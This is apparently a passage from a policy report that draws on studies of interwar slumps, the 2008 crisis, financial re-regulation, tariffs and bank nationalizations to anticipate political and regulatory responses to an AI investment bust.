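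The recession estimates look like the right starting point for predicting the political effects of a share crash, but a bailout or a long slump would be a good reason to expect worse.

### Long slumps between the wars

The length of a slump seems to matter as much as how it begins. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) covers 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. It counts votes for parties that wanted to overthrow the political system, such as fascists and communists. With other factors controlled for, the fascist vote was reliably related to growth over the three years before an election, but not to growth over only the last year or two.

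The average effect was modest. Where fascists already had some support, their vote was about 1.75 percentage points higher when growth over three years was 12.7 points lower. Germany's economy grew by about 18 percent in the three years to 1928 and shrank by about 16 percent in the three years to 1932. In the model, that reversal accounts for 4.7 points of the fascist vote, but the actual increase was about 40 points. Most of Hitler's rise therefore had other causes, or the slump affected the vote in ways that an average across countries does not capture.

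How much the fascist vote rose after 1929 depended heavily on a country's political history. It rose by less than 1.5 percentage points in countries that had been democracies before 1914. In countries that had lost the First World War, it rose by more than 8 points, even excluding Germany, compared with 2.5 points in countries that had not. Extreme parties also won fewer seats where electoral rules required a larger share of the vote to enter parliament.

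Communists gained little overall, although many people at the time saw the Depression as a crisis of capitalism. De Bromhead and colleagues partly blame the communists' own strategy. From 1928 the international movement told its parties to treat social democrats as the main enemy, which ruled out alliances within the working class. Fascists, meanwhile, promised that the state would step in to improve people's lives. An economic shock does not automatically help the party whose theory predicted it, so a crash might not bring voters to the side of people who have warned about AI for years.

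The paper acknowledges that causation could also run the other way, because political extremism can scare off investors and deepen a slump. It argues that this is unlikely to explain the result, since growth measured over a period ending a year before the election also predicts the vote.

Of the possible AI shocks, gradual job losses look most like the long slumps in this study. Automation could keep employment weak through several elections, whereas a share crash followed by a quick recovery would end before three bad years had accumulated. The comparison is imperfect because the study measured output, which automation could raise even as people lose their jobs. Most rich countries today also have the long democratic history that protected countries in the 1930s, though it seems to protect less against populists who work within democracy than against parties that want to abolish it. Norway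 and Sweden were well-established democracies when their populist parties surged around 1990.

### Populists in office

Gains by far-right parties matter for AI policy partly because of whom those parties blame. Funke and colleagues write that far-right rhetoric "often attributes blame to minorities or foreigners." After an AI crash, such a party could easily blame Chinese competitors or foreign engineers, which would favor protectionism over safety tests.

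Some of these parties or their leaders eventually govern. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) examines what populists do in power. It defines a populist as a leader who divides society into "the people" and "the elites" and claims to be the people's only true representative. The researchers searched 770 books, chapters and articles for descriptions of almost 1,500 leaders in 60 countries, and classified 51 presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020 as populists. About half were on the left, so the study covers more than the far right.

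Many of the 51 populist leaders took office after an economic crisis or recession. They stayed in power for eight years on average, twice as long as other leaders. A populist who wins in the fourth year after a crash might therefore still be governing in the twelfth, so the crisis could shape policy even after the far-right vote has fallen back, as it usually has by then.

The study estimated the economic effects by comparing each country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match its economic path before the populist took office. After 15 years, output per person was 10 percent lower than in the synthetic control. Trade and financial ties with other countries weakened, which suggests that populists often carry out their protectionist promises. Checks on the executive, judicial independence and press freedom also declined.

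Populists tend to take power when a country is already in trouble, and no comparison group can fully correct for that. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* tries to do so by also matching countries on the quality of their institutions and their history of crises. Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, re-examined its growth regressions, in which populist rule is associated with growth 0.8 to 1 percentage point lower each year. They did not focus on its findings on trade and institutions, which bear more directly on AI policy. Newer work on Latin America by Magud, Spilimbergo and Werner points the same way on institutions. Ventura (2026), in *Discussion of "Lessons from Populism in Latin America"*, summarizes that work as finding that populist leaders weaken institutions and worsen economic outcomes. Ventura judges it rigorous but raises the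 question of what makes a leader populist.

For AI, the damage to institutions may matter more than the tariffs. A licensing system needs an agency that can refuse a powerful company even when the president wants the model released. A populist leader could easily cast AI companies as part of the elite and be very tough on them, but how tough would depend on the leader's own interests. The rules might no longer apply to a company that came to terms with the leader.

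### Weaker governments and stalled laws

Populists rarely win outright after a crisis. More often, the government struggles to pass legislation. Mian and colleagues found the same weakening of governments in a broader sample, comparing the five years before and after each crisis in 70 rich and poor countries from 1975 to 2010. After a banking crisis, the government's vote share was more than 6 percentage points lower (the average was 56 percent), and the opposition's was 8 points higher. The comparison includes new governments that had replaced the old ones, so the drop doesn't just reflect voters punishing whoever had been in charge. Both governing coalitions and oppositions also split into more parties.

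It is harder to show whether weaker governments pass fewer reforms. Mian and colleagues used an International Monetary Fund index of seven kinds of financial policy, such as bank supervision and interest rate controls. Policy often changed after crises, but usually not by much. The combined score runs from 0 to 21, and specialists consider a 3-point change large. The average change ranged from −0.13 after banking crises to +0.78 after currency crises.

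These averages could hide big reforms in opposite directions, so the paper also counted large changes in either direction. Those estimates were too imprecise to show whether this had happened. Large changes were less common after crises where the government was weaker, but this is only a correlation.

*Resolving Debt Overhang*, by Mian and colleagues, said in the abstract of an early version that polarization after crises "results in legislative stalemate." The 2014 journal version was more cautious, describing the evidence on gridlock as "less clear-cut." The paper's results fit the finding by Gokmen and colleagues that market-opening reforms slow after crises. However, all of these studies concern economic policy rather than technology policy, and a safety law for AI might divide parties along different lines from a banking reform.

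After an economic shock blamed on AI, public anger would probably rise while parliaments became less able to pass complicated laws. A licensing law for frontier AI would have to define which models it covers, create or choose a regulator, and settle what counts as a failed test. Each additional party in a coalition can demand changes or block the bill. A ban on replacing certain workers is much simpler to write, and in some countries the executive can impose a tariff without a new vote in parliament. Fragmentation therefore probably makes blunt measures more likely to pass than safety rules, unless the safety rules are already drafted and have support from several parties.

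The timing of elections could affect whether a government can pass major reforms after a crash. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, under a government elected as the financial crisis unfolded. The gridlock that Mian and colleagues describe came in 2010 and 2011, after voters had turned against that government. A government elected just after an AI crash may have a year or two to pass ambitious legislation, while one already in office when the crash came may have lost the votes it needs. Alesina and colleagues found a similar pattern in budget reforms.

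Governments may not lose support if the shock is an attack. Mian and colleagues ran the same comparison for terrorist attacks that killed at least 50 people and found signs that governments gained votes and the opposition lost them, though there were too few attacks to be sure. Funke and colleagues found that support for the government rose for a time in deep recessions without a banking crisis. If attackers used an AI model to shut down a payment system, voters might also rally behind the government. It would then have both a reason to regulate AI models and the votes to do it, which is much less likely after an investment bust.

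## Financial rules after crises: tightening, loosening and reversal

Governments often have fewer votes after a financial crisis, but many still change the rules for banks. Banking is a useful comparison for AI because people blame a banking crisis on the same industry whose rules governments are reconsidering. On average, governments tightened control of finance only slightly after crises, and they often undid part of the tightening later.

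### Measuring how freely banks and markets operate

A government liberalizes finance when it lets markets decide who gets credit and at what price. To compare countries, Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, scored 35 economies for every year from 1973 to 1996 on six kinds of policy, including interest rates, state ownership of banks and barriers to new banks. Each policy received 0 to 3 points. On interest rates, for example, a country scored 0 if the government set them all, 1 if they could move within a band or below a ceiling, 2 if markets set some of them, and 3 if no restrictions remained. The total runs from 0 for full government control to 18 for full liberalization.

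A later version of the index averages scores for seven areas on a scale from 0 to 1. *Financial re-regulation since the global crisis* (Denk and Gomes, 2017) extends it to 2015 for 43 countries.

These indexes measure government control of finance, which includes more than safety rules. A country's liberalization score falls if it nationalizes a failed bank, caps interest rates or keeps new banks out. In the seven-area version, stricter supervision also lowers the score, and supervision is the only area that closely resembles safety-oriented regulation. A lower score after a crisis could therefore mean that a government had made banks safer, protected existing ones from competition or taken some of them over.

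### The type of crisis and the direction of reform

Abiad and Mody found no policy change in more than three quarters of the country-years they studied. Crises made change more likely, but the direction depended on the type of crisis. In a balance of payments crisis, when a country runs short of foreign currency, the chance of a large step toward liberalization (3 points or more in a year) rose from 3.1 to 9.7 percent. In a banking crisis, that chance fell from 5.5 to 2.6 percent, while the chance of a step back toward government control rose from 2.3 to 9.5 percent. Governments nationalized failing banks or persuaded strong banks to take over weak ones by offering benefits such as a temporary monopoly.

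Recessions made both reforms and reversals more likely. These figures suggest that if an AI bust caused a recession without bank failures, rules would be more likely to change, but they don't indicate in which direction.

*The political economy of financial reform* analyzed the same question with a different statistical method and found that some of these results did not hold up. *What Determines the Likelihood of Structural Reforms*, which covers 60 countries from 1980 to 2005, found that banking crises hasten financial reforms. Studies may disagree partly because they look at different periods after a crisis.

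### How long the tightening lasts

Saka, Campos and colleagues (2020), in *Financial crises and liberalization*, used the seven-area index for 94 countries between 1973 and 2015. Their sample contains 105 banking crises, 121 currency crises and 38 sovereign debt crises, in which a government cannot pay its debts. They estimated:

liberalization = β1 × POST + β0 × PRE + country trend + fixed effects

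POST equals 1 in the year a crisis begins and the next four years, and PRE equals 1 in the five years before it. The effect of a crisis is β1 − β0, the change from the years just before to the years just after. The country trend accounts for some countries liberalizing faster than others regardless of crises. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between countries and policy areas, and changes that affected every country in the same year.

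Crises lowered the index by about 0.03, compared with an average score of 0.58. The drop was largest after sovereign debt crises (0.064), followed by currency crises (0.036) and banking crises (0.021). On the 21-point scale that Mian and colleagues used, the drop after banking crises is less than half a point. The method cannot rule out that part of the change came from something else that tends to accompany a crisis, such as a new government.

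The paper estimated the effect of banking crises separately for each of the following ten years. The index stayed about 0.02 lower for roughly three years and caught up with other countries' after five or six. State ownership of banks changed the most, and by about the sixth year governments had sold the banks they had taken over. Supervision did not clearly tighten, and weak evidence suggests it later loosened. The paper suggests that banks may have lobbied for looser supervision once the public had forgotten the damage.

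In a VoxEU column, they argued that political gridlock is an unlikely explanation for the reversals, because the recovery was quick and gridlock should last. They thought governments intervened to stop the crisis and withdrew when it was over.

*Financial Policymaking After Crises* (Saka, Ji and De Grauwe, 2020), a second paper by three of the same researchers, is less reassuring. It tracked all types of crisis year by year and found that the average tightening had not reversed after five years. The tightening occurred only in democracies, which contradicts earlier work by Gokmen and colleagues, and was almost four times as large under leaders barred by term limits from running again.

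After a crisis, leaders who could run again acted at once, mainly by restricting flows of money across borders and tightening bank supervision, but these measures faded. Leaders who could not run again controlled interest rates and made it harder to open new banks. They acted about three years later, usually after the emergency had passed, and their measures lasted. Saka, Ji and De Grauwe think these leaders were doing favors for existing banks, perhaps with later jobs in mind. The effects did tend to be larger in countries where more politicians had moved into banking, but the samples were small and the differences were not always statistically clear.

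For AI, this fits Romano's point that the largest companies may want to keep the rules that suit them. Like the term-limited leaders in the study, an American president in a second term does not face reelection. But of the 21 places in the sample where a term limit had ever applied to a leader, 15 were in Latin America, so the result may not carry over well to the United States.

### Dagher's regulatory cycle

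Most of the statistical studies begin when a crisis is close, so they cover little of how rules weakened during the boom. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, follows ten booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the 2008 crises in the United States, Ireland and Spain. In most of them, governments loosened rules and supervised less closely as the boom grew, often while subsidizing credit. After the crash, voters usually removed the government, and its successor created new supervisory bodies and rewrote the rules, though the new rules did not always last through the next boom.

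England went through the whole cycle, though slowly. Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, near the peak of the boom. The act required new joint-stock companies to get Parliament's approval, and the South Sea Company had pushed for it because the newcomers were competing for investors' money. The act remained law for about a century after the crash. In June 1825, during another boom, members of Parliament who had invested in new companies helped repeal it. A panic followed within months, and close to 10 percent of English banks had failed by the end of 1826.

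The public blamed this second crash on the Bank of England, which had been the only bank allowed to operate as a joint-stock company. Parliament responded with an act in 1826 that let other joint-stock banks form more than 65 miles from London. If the public blames a protected company for a crash, the natural remedy may be more competition.

Dagher started from a list of ten great bubbles by the economic historians Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber. He dropped three episodes, including the Dutch tulip mania, added the crisis of 1825, and treated the American, Irish and Spanish booms of the 2000s as separate cases. All the cases are famous crashes, and the study has no comparison group of booms that ended quietly or busts that changed no rules. It therefore shows that the cycle is common among the worst crises, but not how often an ordinary bust would set it off.

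Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fits the pattern least well. Sweden had liberalized its banks without letting supervision weaken, and its government changed the regulatory system less afterwards. Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption may dampen the cycle.

Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), in a theoretical paper also called *Regulatory Cycles*, show how elections could make the cycle more extreme. In their model, competent politicians take risks with regulation to prove their competence to voters. In an earlier version of the model, these politicians loosened rules too much when voters were optimistic and tightened them too much after a crash.

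Dagher also compared bank rules across countries using a World Bank survey that ran four times between 2001 and 2011. Rules tightened more in countries where the crisis had cost the government more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an AI bust in which shareholders bore most of the losses would lead to less regulation than one that needed a bailout.

### The Dodd-Frank Act from drafting to partial repeal

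Some of the Dodd-Frank Act's main ideas were older than the crisis. Brooksley Born, then head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), raised the case for regulating privately traded derivatives in 1998, but Congress exempted most of them in 2000. In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give shareholders a vote on executive pay, and Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a federal agency to protect borrowers. All three ideas became part of the act. Other parts came out of the crisis, such as the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Existing proposals therefore had an advantage, as Kingdon's theory predicts, but the two years between the crisis and the act gave lawmakers enough time to add new ones.

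Congress left most of the details of the Dodd-Frank Act to regulators, who took years to write the rules. The law firm Davis Polk tracked their progress in *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2012), *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

| Date | Rules required | Finished | Not yet proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 398 | 119 (30 percent) | 142 |
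| July 2014 | 398 | 208 (52 percent) | 96 |
| July 2016 | 390 | 274 (70 percent) | 80 |

Progress varied between agencies. By mid-2014 the CFTC had finished 50 of its 60 rules, while the Securities and Exchange Commission had finished 42 of 95, according to Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014). Delay also created a risk that an opponent of the act would take office before the rules were finished. Donald Trump, who had promised to dismantle the act, became president six months after the last count in the table.

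Lobbyists won changes both before and after the act passed. Car dealers secured an exemption from the new consumer agency. In December 2014, after lobbying by Citigroup and other large banks, Congress repealed most of a section that would have forced banks to move some derivatives trading out of the units that hold insured deposits. Congress put the repeal in a spending bill it needed to pass to keep the government open, which shows that the packaging tactic Rodrik described also works for removing rules.

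Factors other than lobbying also influenced how strict the rules became. *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* (James, 2022) argues that regulators' own ideas about the purpose of regulation, along with concerns about reputation, contributed to the difference in strictness between American rules for banks and those for asset managers from 2008 to 2018. If the same is true of AI, who runs a new agency could matter as much as the wording of the law.

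In 2018 Congress loosened the Dodd-Frank Act with support from both parties. The new law raised the size at which a bank automatically faces stricter federal rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion (Arnold & Porter, *Senate Passes Bill Modifying the Dodd-Frank Act and Providing Other Regulatory Relief*, 2018). Most of its other provisions helped banks with less than $10 billion. The bill exempted banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion from all the stricter rules except the requirement to have a risk committee (Congressional Research Service, *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)*, 2018). Supporters called this targeted relief, and opponents said it removed important protections to benefit large, profitable banks. The House had voted in 2017 for a much broader repeal, but the Senate never passed it.

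Regulators have since loosened the rules further. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve changed its stress tests, which estimate whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It said the changes would make the tests more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). The board voted 6–1 to average results over two years and to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). A week later the Fed was also planning to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). Davis-Diver (2026) warns in *The Best Protection Against Financial Crises Is Being Destroyed* that banks funding their loans with less capital may start lending to riskier borrowers.

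Much of Dodd-Frank is still law sixteen years after it passed, but in a weaker form, so Romano and Coffee were each partly right. The latest loosening came during the AI investment boom, as Dagher's cycle would predict, and could leave banks less able to absorb losses on loans connected to data centers.

### The European response

European governments also tightened their rules after 2008, but through many separate laws. Average financial liberalization across the European Union fell to about its level in 2000, as Saka and colleagues show. Bank supervision and state ownership of banks changed most visibly, according to Denk and Gomes. Spain, for example, made its regional savings banks transfer their banking business to new commercial banks under the central bank's supervision, and barred elected officials from the savings banks' governing bodies. In 2014 the European Central Bank took over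 direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area.

In their statistical tests, however, Saka and colleagues found no clear effect of crises on liberalization within the EU. The sample was small, and EU membership may limit how far a country can restrict its markets. They also suggest that European banks, which provide a large share of the region's finance, may have had more power to resist restrictions.

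Europe's attempt to separate ordinary banking from risky trading shows how a reform that comes late can fail. The United States adopted the Volcker rule in the 2010 act, but the European Commission did not propose its own law until 2014. According to *Update financial reforms* by SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns for stricter rules on corporations, the EU later dropped the proposal because member states and the European Parliament could not agree. Even so, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz judged in *Regulatory Reform* (2017) that the US and European financial systems were far more resilient than a decade earlier.

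### How far the lessons carry over to AI

In 2010, financial regulators already had examiners inside banks, standard accounts and decades of data on bank failures. They also had an agreed measure to tighten, the capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its assets. Regulators of frontier AI have few of these. The institutions overseeing it are new, and experts do not agree on what test result would show that a model is safe enough to release. Established agencies needed six years to finish 70 percent of Dodd-Frank's rules. A new AI agency could easily need longer, and frontier AI would change far more in that time than banking did.

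A clear numerical threshold also makes a rule easy to weaken. In 2018 Congress released many banks from stricter rules by changing a single number. A law that applied only to AI models above a certain amount of computing power would be just as easy to weaken, and few voters would notice.

The comparison with financial regulation is weakest on what regulators can learn from losses. A bank's failure is evidence that it took too much risk, which bank rules try to prevent. But an AI developer can go bankrupt because customers would not pay enough for a safe model, and a profitable developer can release a dangerous one. Legislators would therefore learn little from an investment bust about which models needed testing, or for what.

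Rules on conduct, disclosure and audits could still carry over, because they depend less on knowing how dangerous a model is. Suppose investors learned after a crash that a developer had exaggerated what its models could do and hidden poor test results. Legislators would have good reason to make developers publish test results, pay for independent audits and protect employees who report false claims. Sarbanes-Oxley took a similar approach to accounting fraud. With the right expertise, auditors who have access to a company's tests of whether a model can do office work could also check its tests of whether the model can help attackers break into a bank.

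Such rules would not automatically improve safety. Laws that protect investors require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a danger to other people may not affect the share price until it causes harm. Legislators would have to write tests for severe harm into the disclosure duties. Otherwise, the rules could improve the auditing of revenue forecasts without making models safer.

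## Trade barriers and state ownership after crises

Besides rewriting an industry's rules, governments can respond to a crash by shutting out foreign competitors or by buying failing companies.

### Who raised tariffs in the 1930s

The Great Depression is the usual example of a slump that led countries to restrict trade, but some hardly did so. In *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, Eichengreen and Irwin (2010) found that the countries that stayed on the gold standard, which committed them to a fixed price for their currency in gold, restricted trade the most.

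These governments had few other ways to fight the slump. Cutting interest rates would have sent gold abroad, and most politicians believed budgets should balance even in a recession. Tariffs and quotas at least shifted spending toward domestic goods and slowed the loss of gold. Countries that left the gold standard could cut interest rates, and their cheaper currencies helped their exporters, so they had less need for trade barriers.

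The best-known tariff of the period, the American Smoot-Hawley Act of June 1930, raised the average tariff on dutiable imports from 40 to 47 percent. It was not really a response to the Depression, because a House committee had set most of the rates in early 1929, before the downturn began. According to Eichengreen and Irwin, the great wave of trade barriers began with the European banking and currency crisis of summer 1931, when foreign loans to Germany dried up and the panic spread to Britain. That was almost two years after the share crash of October 1929.

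Their main statistical test compares the tariffs of 40 countries in 1928 and 1935:

change in log(1 + tariff) = a + b × (gold value of the currency in 1935 ÷ gold value in 1928) + controls

The simplest estimate of b is 0.09, which means that a country whose currency had lost 40 percent of its gold value would have a tariff about 4 percentage points lower than a country still on gold. This pattern could also arise if governments that disliked free trade happened to like the gold standard. To address this, the study used only the part of currency policy that earlier circumstances predict, such as high inflation in the early 1920s, and the estimates became larger. The evidence is still fairly weak, because the estimates are statistically significant only by a lenient standard and the simplest version explains about a tenth of the variation between countries. The argument is more convincing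 because Eichengreen and Irwin found the same pattern in import quotas, and because countries with currency controls cut their imports by about 23 percent more than the fall in their output would predict.

Britain left the gold standard in September 1931 but still imposed a 10 percent tariff the following February. The Conservatives had wanted a tariff for years, and an election during the crisis had given them more power. This is close to what Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

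If the same logic holds today, an AI investment bust should produce few new tariffs in countries with floating currencies, because their central banks can cut interest rates instead. Rate cuts would help less with automation, because they increase spending in general but would not bring back an occupation that AI had taken over. A government under pressure would therefore have fewer alternatives to limits on replacing workers with AI.

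### Why 2008 brought few new tariffs

Hoekman (2012) reports in *So Far So Good* that world trade fell faster in 2008 and 2009 than in the Depression, but that tariffs hardly rose. In *Is Protectionism on the Rise*, Kee, Neagu Constantinescu and Nicita (2013) compared the trade policies of about 100 countries in 2008 and 2009, giving more weight to tariffs on products that a country imports heavily and on products whose imports respond strongly to price. They found that only a few countries, including Russia, Argentina, Turkey and China, had raised tariffs on major imports. The United States and the European Union relied mainly on antidumping duties, which governments charge on goods they judge foreign firms to be selling too cheaply.

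Together these measures may have reduced world imports by $43 billion. A VoxEU column by the same researchers puts this at 0.4 percent of world imports, in a year when imports fell by 24 percent. New tariffs and duties therefore explain at most about 2 percent of the fall.

Hoekman credits international supply chains with discouraging tariffs. Imported parts make up about 30 percent of the value of the world's exports, so a government that taxes imported parts raises its own exporters' costs. Instead of taxing imports, rich countries gave money to domestic firms, including carmakers.

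The result for 2008 seems to be typical of modern slumps. Rose (2013), in *The March of an Economic Idea*, tested whether protection still rises when economies shrink, using data on more than 180 countries:

protection = country effect + year effect + γ × business cycle

The business cycle term measures how far output is above its trend, so γ is negative if barriers rise in recessions. Rose combined six measures of protection, such as average tariffs and antidumping cases, with five measures of the cycle. Only two of the 30 estimates were distinguishable from zero, about as many as chance would produce. The year effects could hide a rise in barriers that every country made during the same global slump, but removing them did not change the result. Barriers also did not rise significantly around 327 deep recessions, in which an economy went from growth to a contraction of at least 2 percent.

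Before the First World War, protection probably did rise in slumps, though the pattern is clear only in three-year averages and mostly disappears in annual data. To find out why this changed, Rose compared modern countries that differ in nine respects. Neither countries with fixed exchange rates nor those deep in international supply chains responded to recessions differently from others. These results count against both explanations above. Perhaps no recent government has been as constrained as those on the gold standard were in 1931, but that is a guess.

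After ruling out the other explanations, Rose suggested that economists had persuaded governments to leave trade alone in recessions. Rose hoped that protection would keep declining, but the United States raised tariffs sharply in 2018 and again in 2025, both times in a growing economy. Those increases fit Rose's main finding that barriers no longer follow the business cycle. After an AI crash, who is in office would probably be a better predictor of tariffs than the depth of the recession.

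### Why the counts disagree

Global Trade Alert, an independent monitoring project that began in 2009, reports far more trade distortion over the same years. By its count, just over 70 percent of the world's goods exports in 2018 faced at least one distortion that governments had introduced since November 2008 and not removed. The World Trade Organization (WTO) found in 2017 that restrictions imposed by the G20, a group of large economies, covered about half a percent of the group's imports.

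Most of the gap arises because the two sources count different measures. The WTO's headline figures cover a limited list of measures that mostly apply at the border, such as tariffs and export duties. Global Trade Alert counts any government action that favors domestic firms over foreign rivals, including subsidies, bailouts and preferences in public purchasing. In 2018, about 61 percent of exports competed with firms whose governments offered them some incentive to export, and about 21 percent competed with local firms that had received a bailout or other state money. Only 13 percent faced a higher tariff. *A Snapshot of contemporary protectionism*, which uses Global Trade Alert's data, reports that more than half of the discriminatory measures in each quarter of an 18-month period were neither tariffs nor trade-defense duties.

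Global Trade Alert also keeps searching for measures from earlier years, while the WTO leaves its old totals unchanged and depends on governments to confirm what they have done. In a 2014 VoxEU column, Simon Evenett, who runs Global Trade Alert, reported that one such search had found another 2,001 government actions. The two counts were fairly close at first. For roughly the first three years of the crisis, Hoekman gives 1,243 measures from the WTO, about three quarters of them restrictive, and 1,593 from Global Trade Alert, of which 1,187 discriminated against foreign suppliers.

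Neither count measures harm. An export counts as affected whether the subsidy to its rival is trivial or enormous, so the 70 percent figure doesn't contradict Kee and colleagues' estimate of how much trade the new barriers prevented. A more serious problem is that nobody monitored these policies comprehensively before 2008, so, as Hoekman points out, it is impossible to say whether governments were intervening more than they had before the crisis.

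The crisis clearly did not bring back the tariffs of the 1930s, and governments helped domestic firms mostly with money. It is plausible but unproven that the crisis led them to give more of this help. After an AI bust, subsidies and purchasing preferences for domestic AI companies look more likely than broad tariffs. They also attract less attention, and the industry has a reason to ask for them because some of its companies would receive the money.

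### Trade measures for AI

The AI counterparts of these barriers would be tariffs on chips, bans on foreign models, and rules requiring companies to store data or run AI inside the country. Governments had introduced barriers of all three kinds before any crash. In January 2026 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced AI chips, with exemptions for many domestic uses. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot, and Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices. A 2017 Chinese law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep important data in China, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told state-funded data centers to use domestic AI chips.

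Governments usually justify trade barriers in AI on grounds of privacy and national security. After a crash, officials could also cite lost jobs and savings to support barriers they already wanted. To show later that a crash increased protectionism in AI, researchers will need a list of the measures in force beforehand, which trade researchers lacked in 2008.

An investment bust could also change who opposes these measures. In a boom, hyperscalers have good reason to oppose chip tariffs because they import huge numbers of chips. After a bust, they would buy far fewer, while domestic chip makers would badly need customers.

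A ban on foreign models would be easy to present as a safety measure. If American developers failed while cheap Chinese models kept their customers, politicians could blame the Chinese models for the failures and call them dangerous. The ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can download the best Chinese models as files. A government could realistically keep them out of public agencies and regulated industries such as banking, but not off private computers.

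### How often governments take ownership of banks

State ownership is a common response to banking crises and has become more common. *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2021) covers 1,946 government interventions in 911 crises and near-crises, from Rome in the year 33 to 2019.

| Type of intervention | Share of all interventions |
|---|---|
| Emergency lending | 29 percent |
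| Guarantees of deposits, other debts or assets | 16 percent |
| Capital injections, in which the state takes an ownership interest | 15 percent |
| Changes to rules, including bank holidays | 14 percent |
| Restructuring or closing banks | 13 percent |

Before 1945, governments mostly lent money or suspended rules. Capital injections have been the largest category of intervention since 1972, and since 2000 they have made up more than a quarter of all interventions. Capital injections and guarantees together account for more than half of interventions in countries where income per person is above $30,000, compared with less than a quarter where it is below $8,000. Part of this difference arises because most of the rich-country cases are recent.

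The 15 percent figure includes nationalizations, small purchases of shares, and plans that governments announced but never carried out, so outright nationalization is rarer than 15 percent. Guarantees and loans are usually the easier choice.

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia 2026) extends the other main record of these crises to 2025. An earlier edition, covering 151 crises up to 2017, treats nationalization as a separate category. In that edition, the typical initial cost of government intervention is 6.7 percent of a year's national output in rich countries and 10 percent in poorer ones.

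These databases are less useful for judging how likely nationalization is after a crash. Laeven and Valencia use large-scale intervention as one of their criteria for a systemic crisis, so their database can easily miss crashes that governments left alone. Metrick and Schmelzing's database has a similar problem, because they found about half of its 911 episodes by searching for interventions. Both databases also concern banks, whose failure can stop payments within days. An AI developer's failure would not do that unless banks had lent it a great deal or come to depend on its models.

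### Four rescues compared

The Swedish, British and American rescues show what governments do with companies once they own them. The American insurer AIG had agreed to cover banks' losses on mortgage securities but could not pay. Of the four cases, General Motors (GM) is the most like an AI developer, because it was an industrial company whose failure threatened jobs more than the payment system.

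| Rescue | Terms | Control | Exit | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordbanken and Gota Bank, Sweden, 1992 | The state bought out Nordbanken's private shareholders and took over the failed Gota | Full ownership, with bad loans moved to separate companies | Sales from 1995 to 2013 | Initial cost of about 4 percent of national output; estimates of the final cost run from about 2 percent to almost nothing |
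| Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds, Britain, 2008 | About £45 billion for shares in RBS and £20 billion for shares in Lloyds | Up to 84 percent of RBS and 43 percent of Lloyds, held through an arm's-length company | Lloyds in 2017, RBS in 2025 | A loss of about £10 billion on RBS and a gain of about £0.9 billion on Lloyds |
| AIG, United States, 2008 | An $85 billion loan at a high interest rate, in return for 79.9 percent of the company; total commitments later reached $182 billion | A new chief executive; trustees held the government's shares | December 2012 | A gain of about $23 billion |
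| GM, United States, 2009 | About $50 billion, and a bankruptcy that wiped out the old shareholders | 61 percent of the new company; the government had already forced out the chief executive | December 2013 | A loss of about $11 billion |

These cash results leave out the interest the governments paid to borrow the money, and including it turns the small profit on Lloyds into a loss. They also leave out the damage the rescues may have prevented, which is very hard to measure, though preventing it was the main reason for the rescues.

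By this report's definition, all of these were nationalizations except Lloyds, where the state held a minority stake. None looks like an attempt to run an industry. The governments made big decisions at the start, such as replacing managers, limiting pay and dividends, or closing factories, and then left daily business to professionals. President Obama said he had no interest in running GM. Britain asked its banks to keep lending to homeowners and small firms, but the company managing the government's shares had instructions to act like a commercial investor.

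Officials had practical reasons to hold back. They wanted private buyers for the shares, and buyers pay less for a company that takes orders from ministers. A bank that politicians control may also lend to their friends. Governments had bought the shares to end a panic, so the reason for owning them mostly disappeared once the panic was over, which fits the pattern that Saka and colleagues found across many countries. Selling the RBS shares took 17 years because successive governments were reluctant to sell at a large loss.

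Passive ownership can expose a government to blame for decisions it leaves to a company's managers, as happened with AIG. In March 2009, when the government owned almost 80 percent of the company, AIG paid $165 million in bonuses to the unit that had caused most of its losses. The House of Representatives voted 328–93 to tax such bonuses at 90 percent, but the Senate never took up the bill.

### What would differ for an AI developer

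A failed bank still owns its loans, and borrowers repay them no matter who owns the bank, but much of an AI developer's value lies in models that rivals may overtake within months and in researchers who can leave. A government that bought a developer and upset its staff might be left with outdated models and a long data center lease. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within days.

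Waiting to sell would also cost more with an AI developer than with a bank. Sweden could hold bank shares for two decades while property prices recovered, but an AI developer needs billions of dollars a year for computing to keep up with competitors. Its owner would have to keep paying or let it fall behind. A government is therefore more likely to sell the developer to a hyperscaler than to own it for long, much as governments often arrange for a strong bank to take over a weak one. The sale would save the developer but leave the industry more concentrated.

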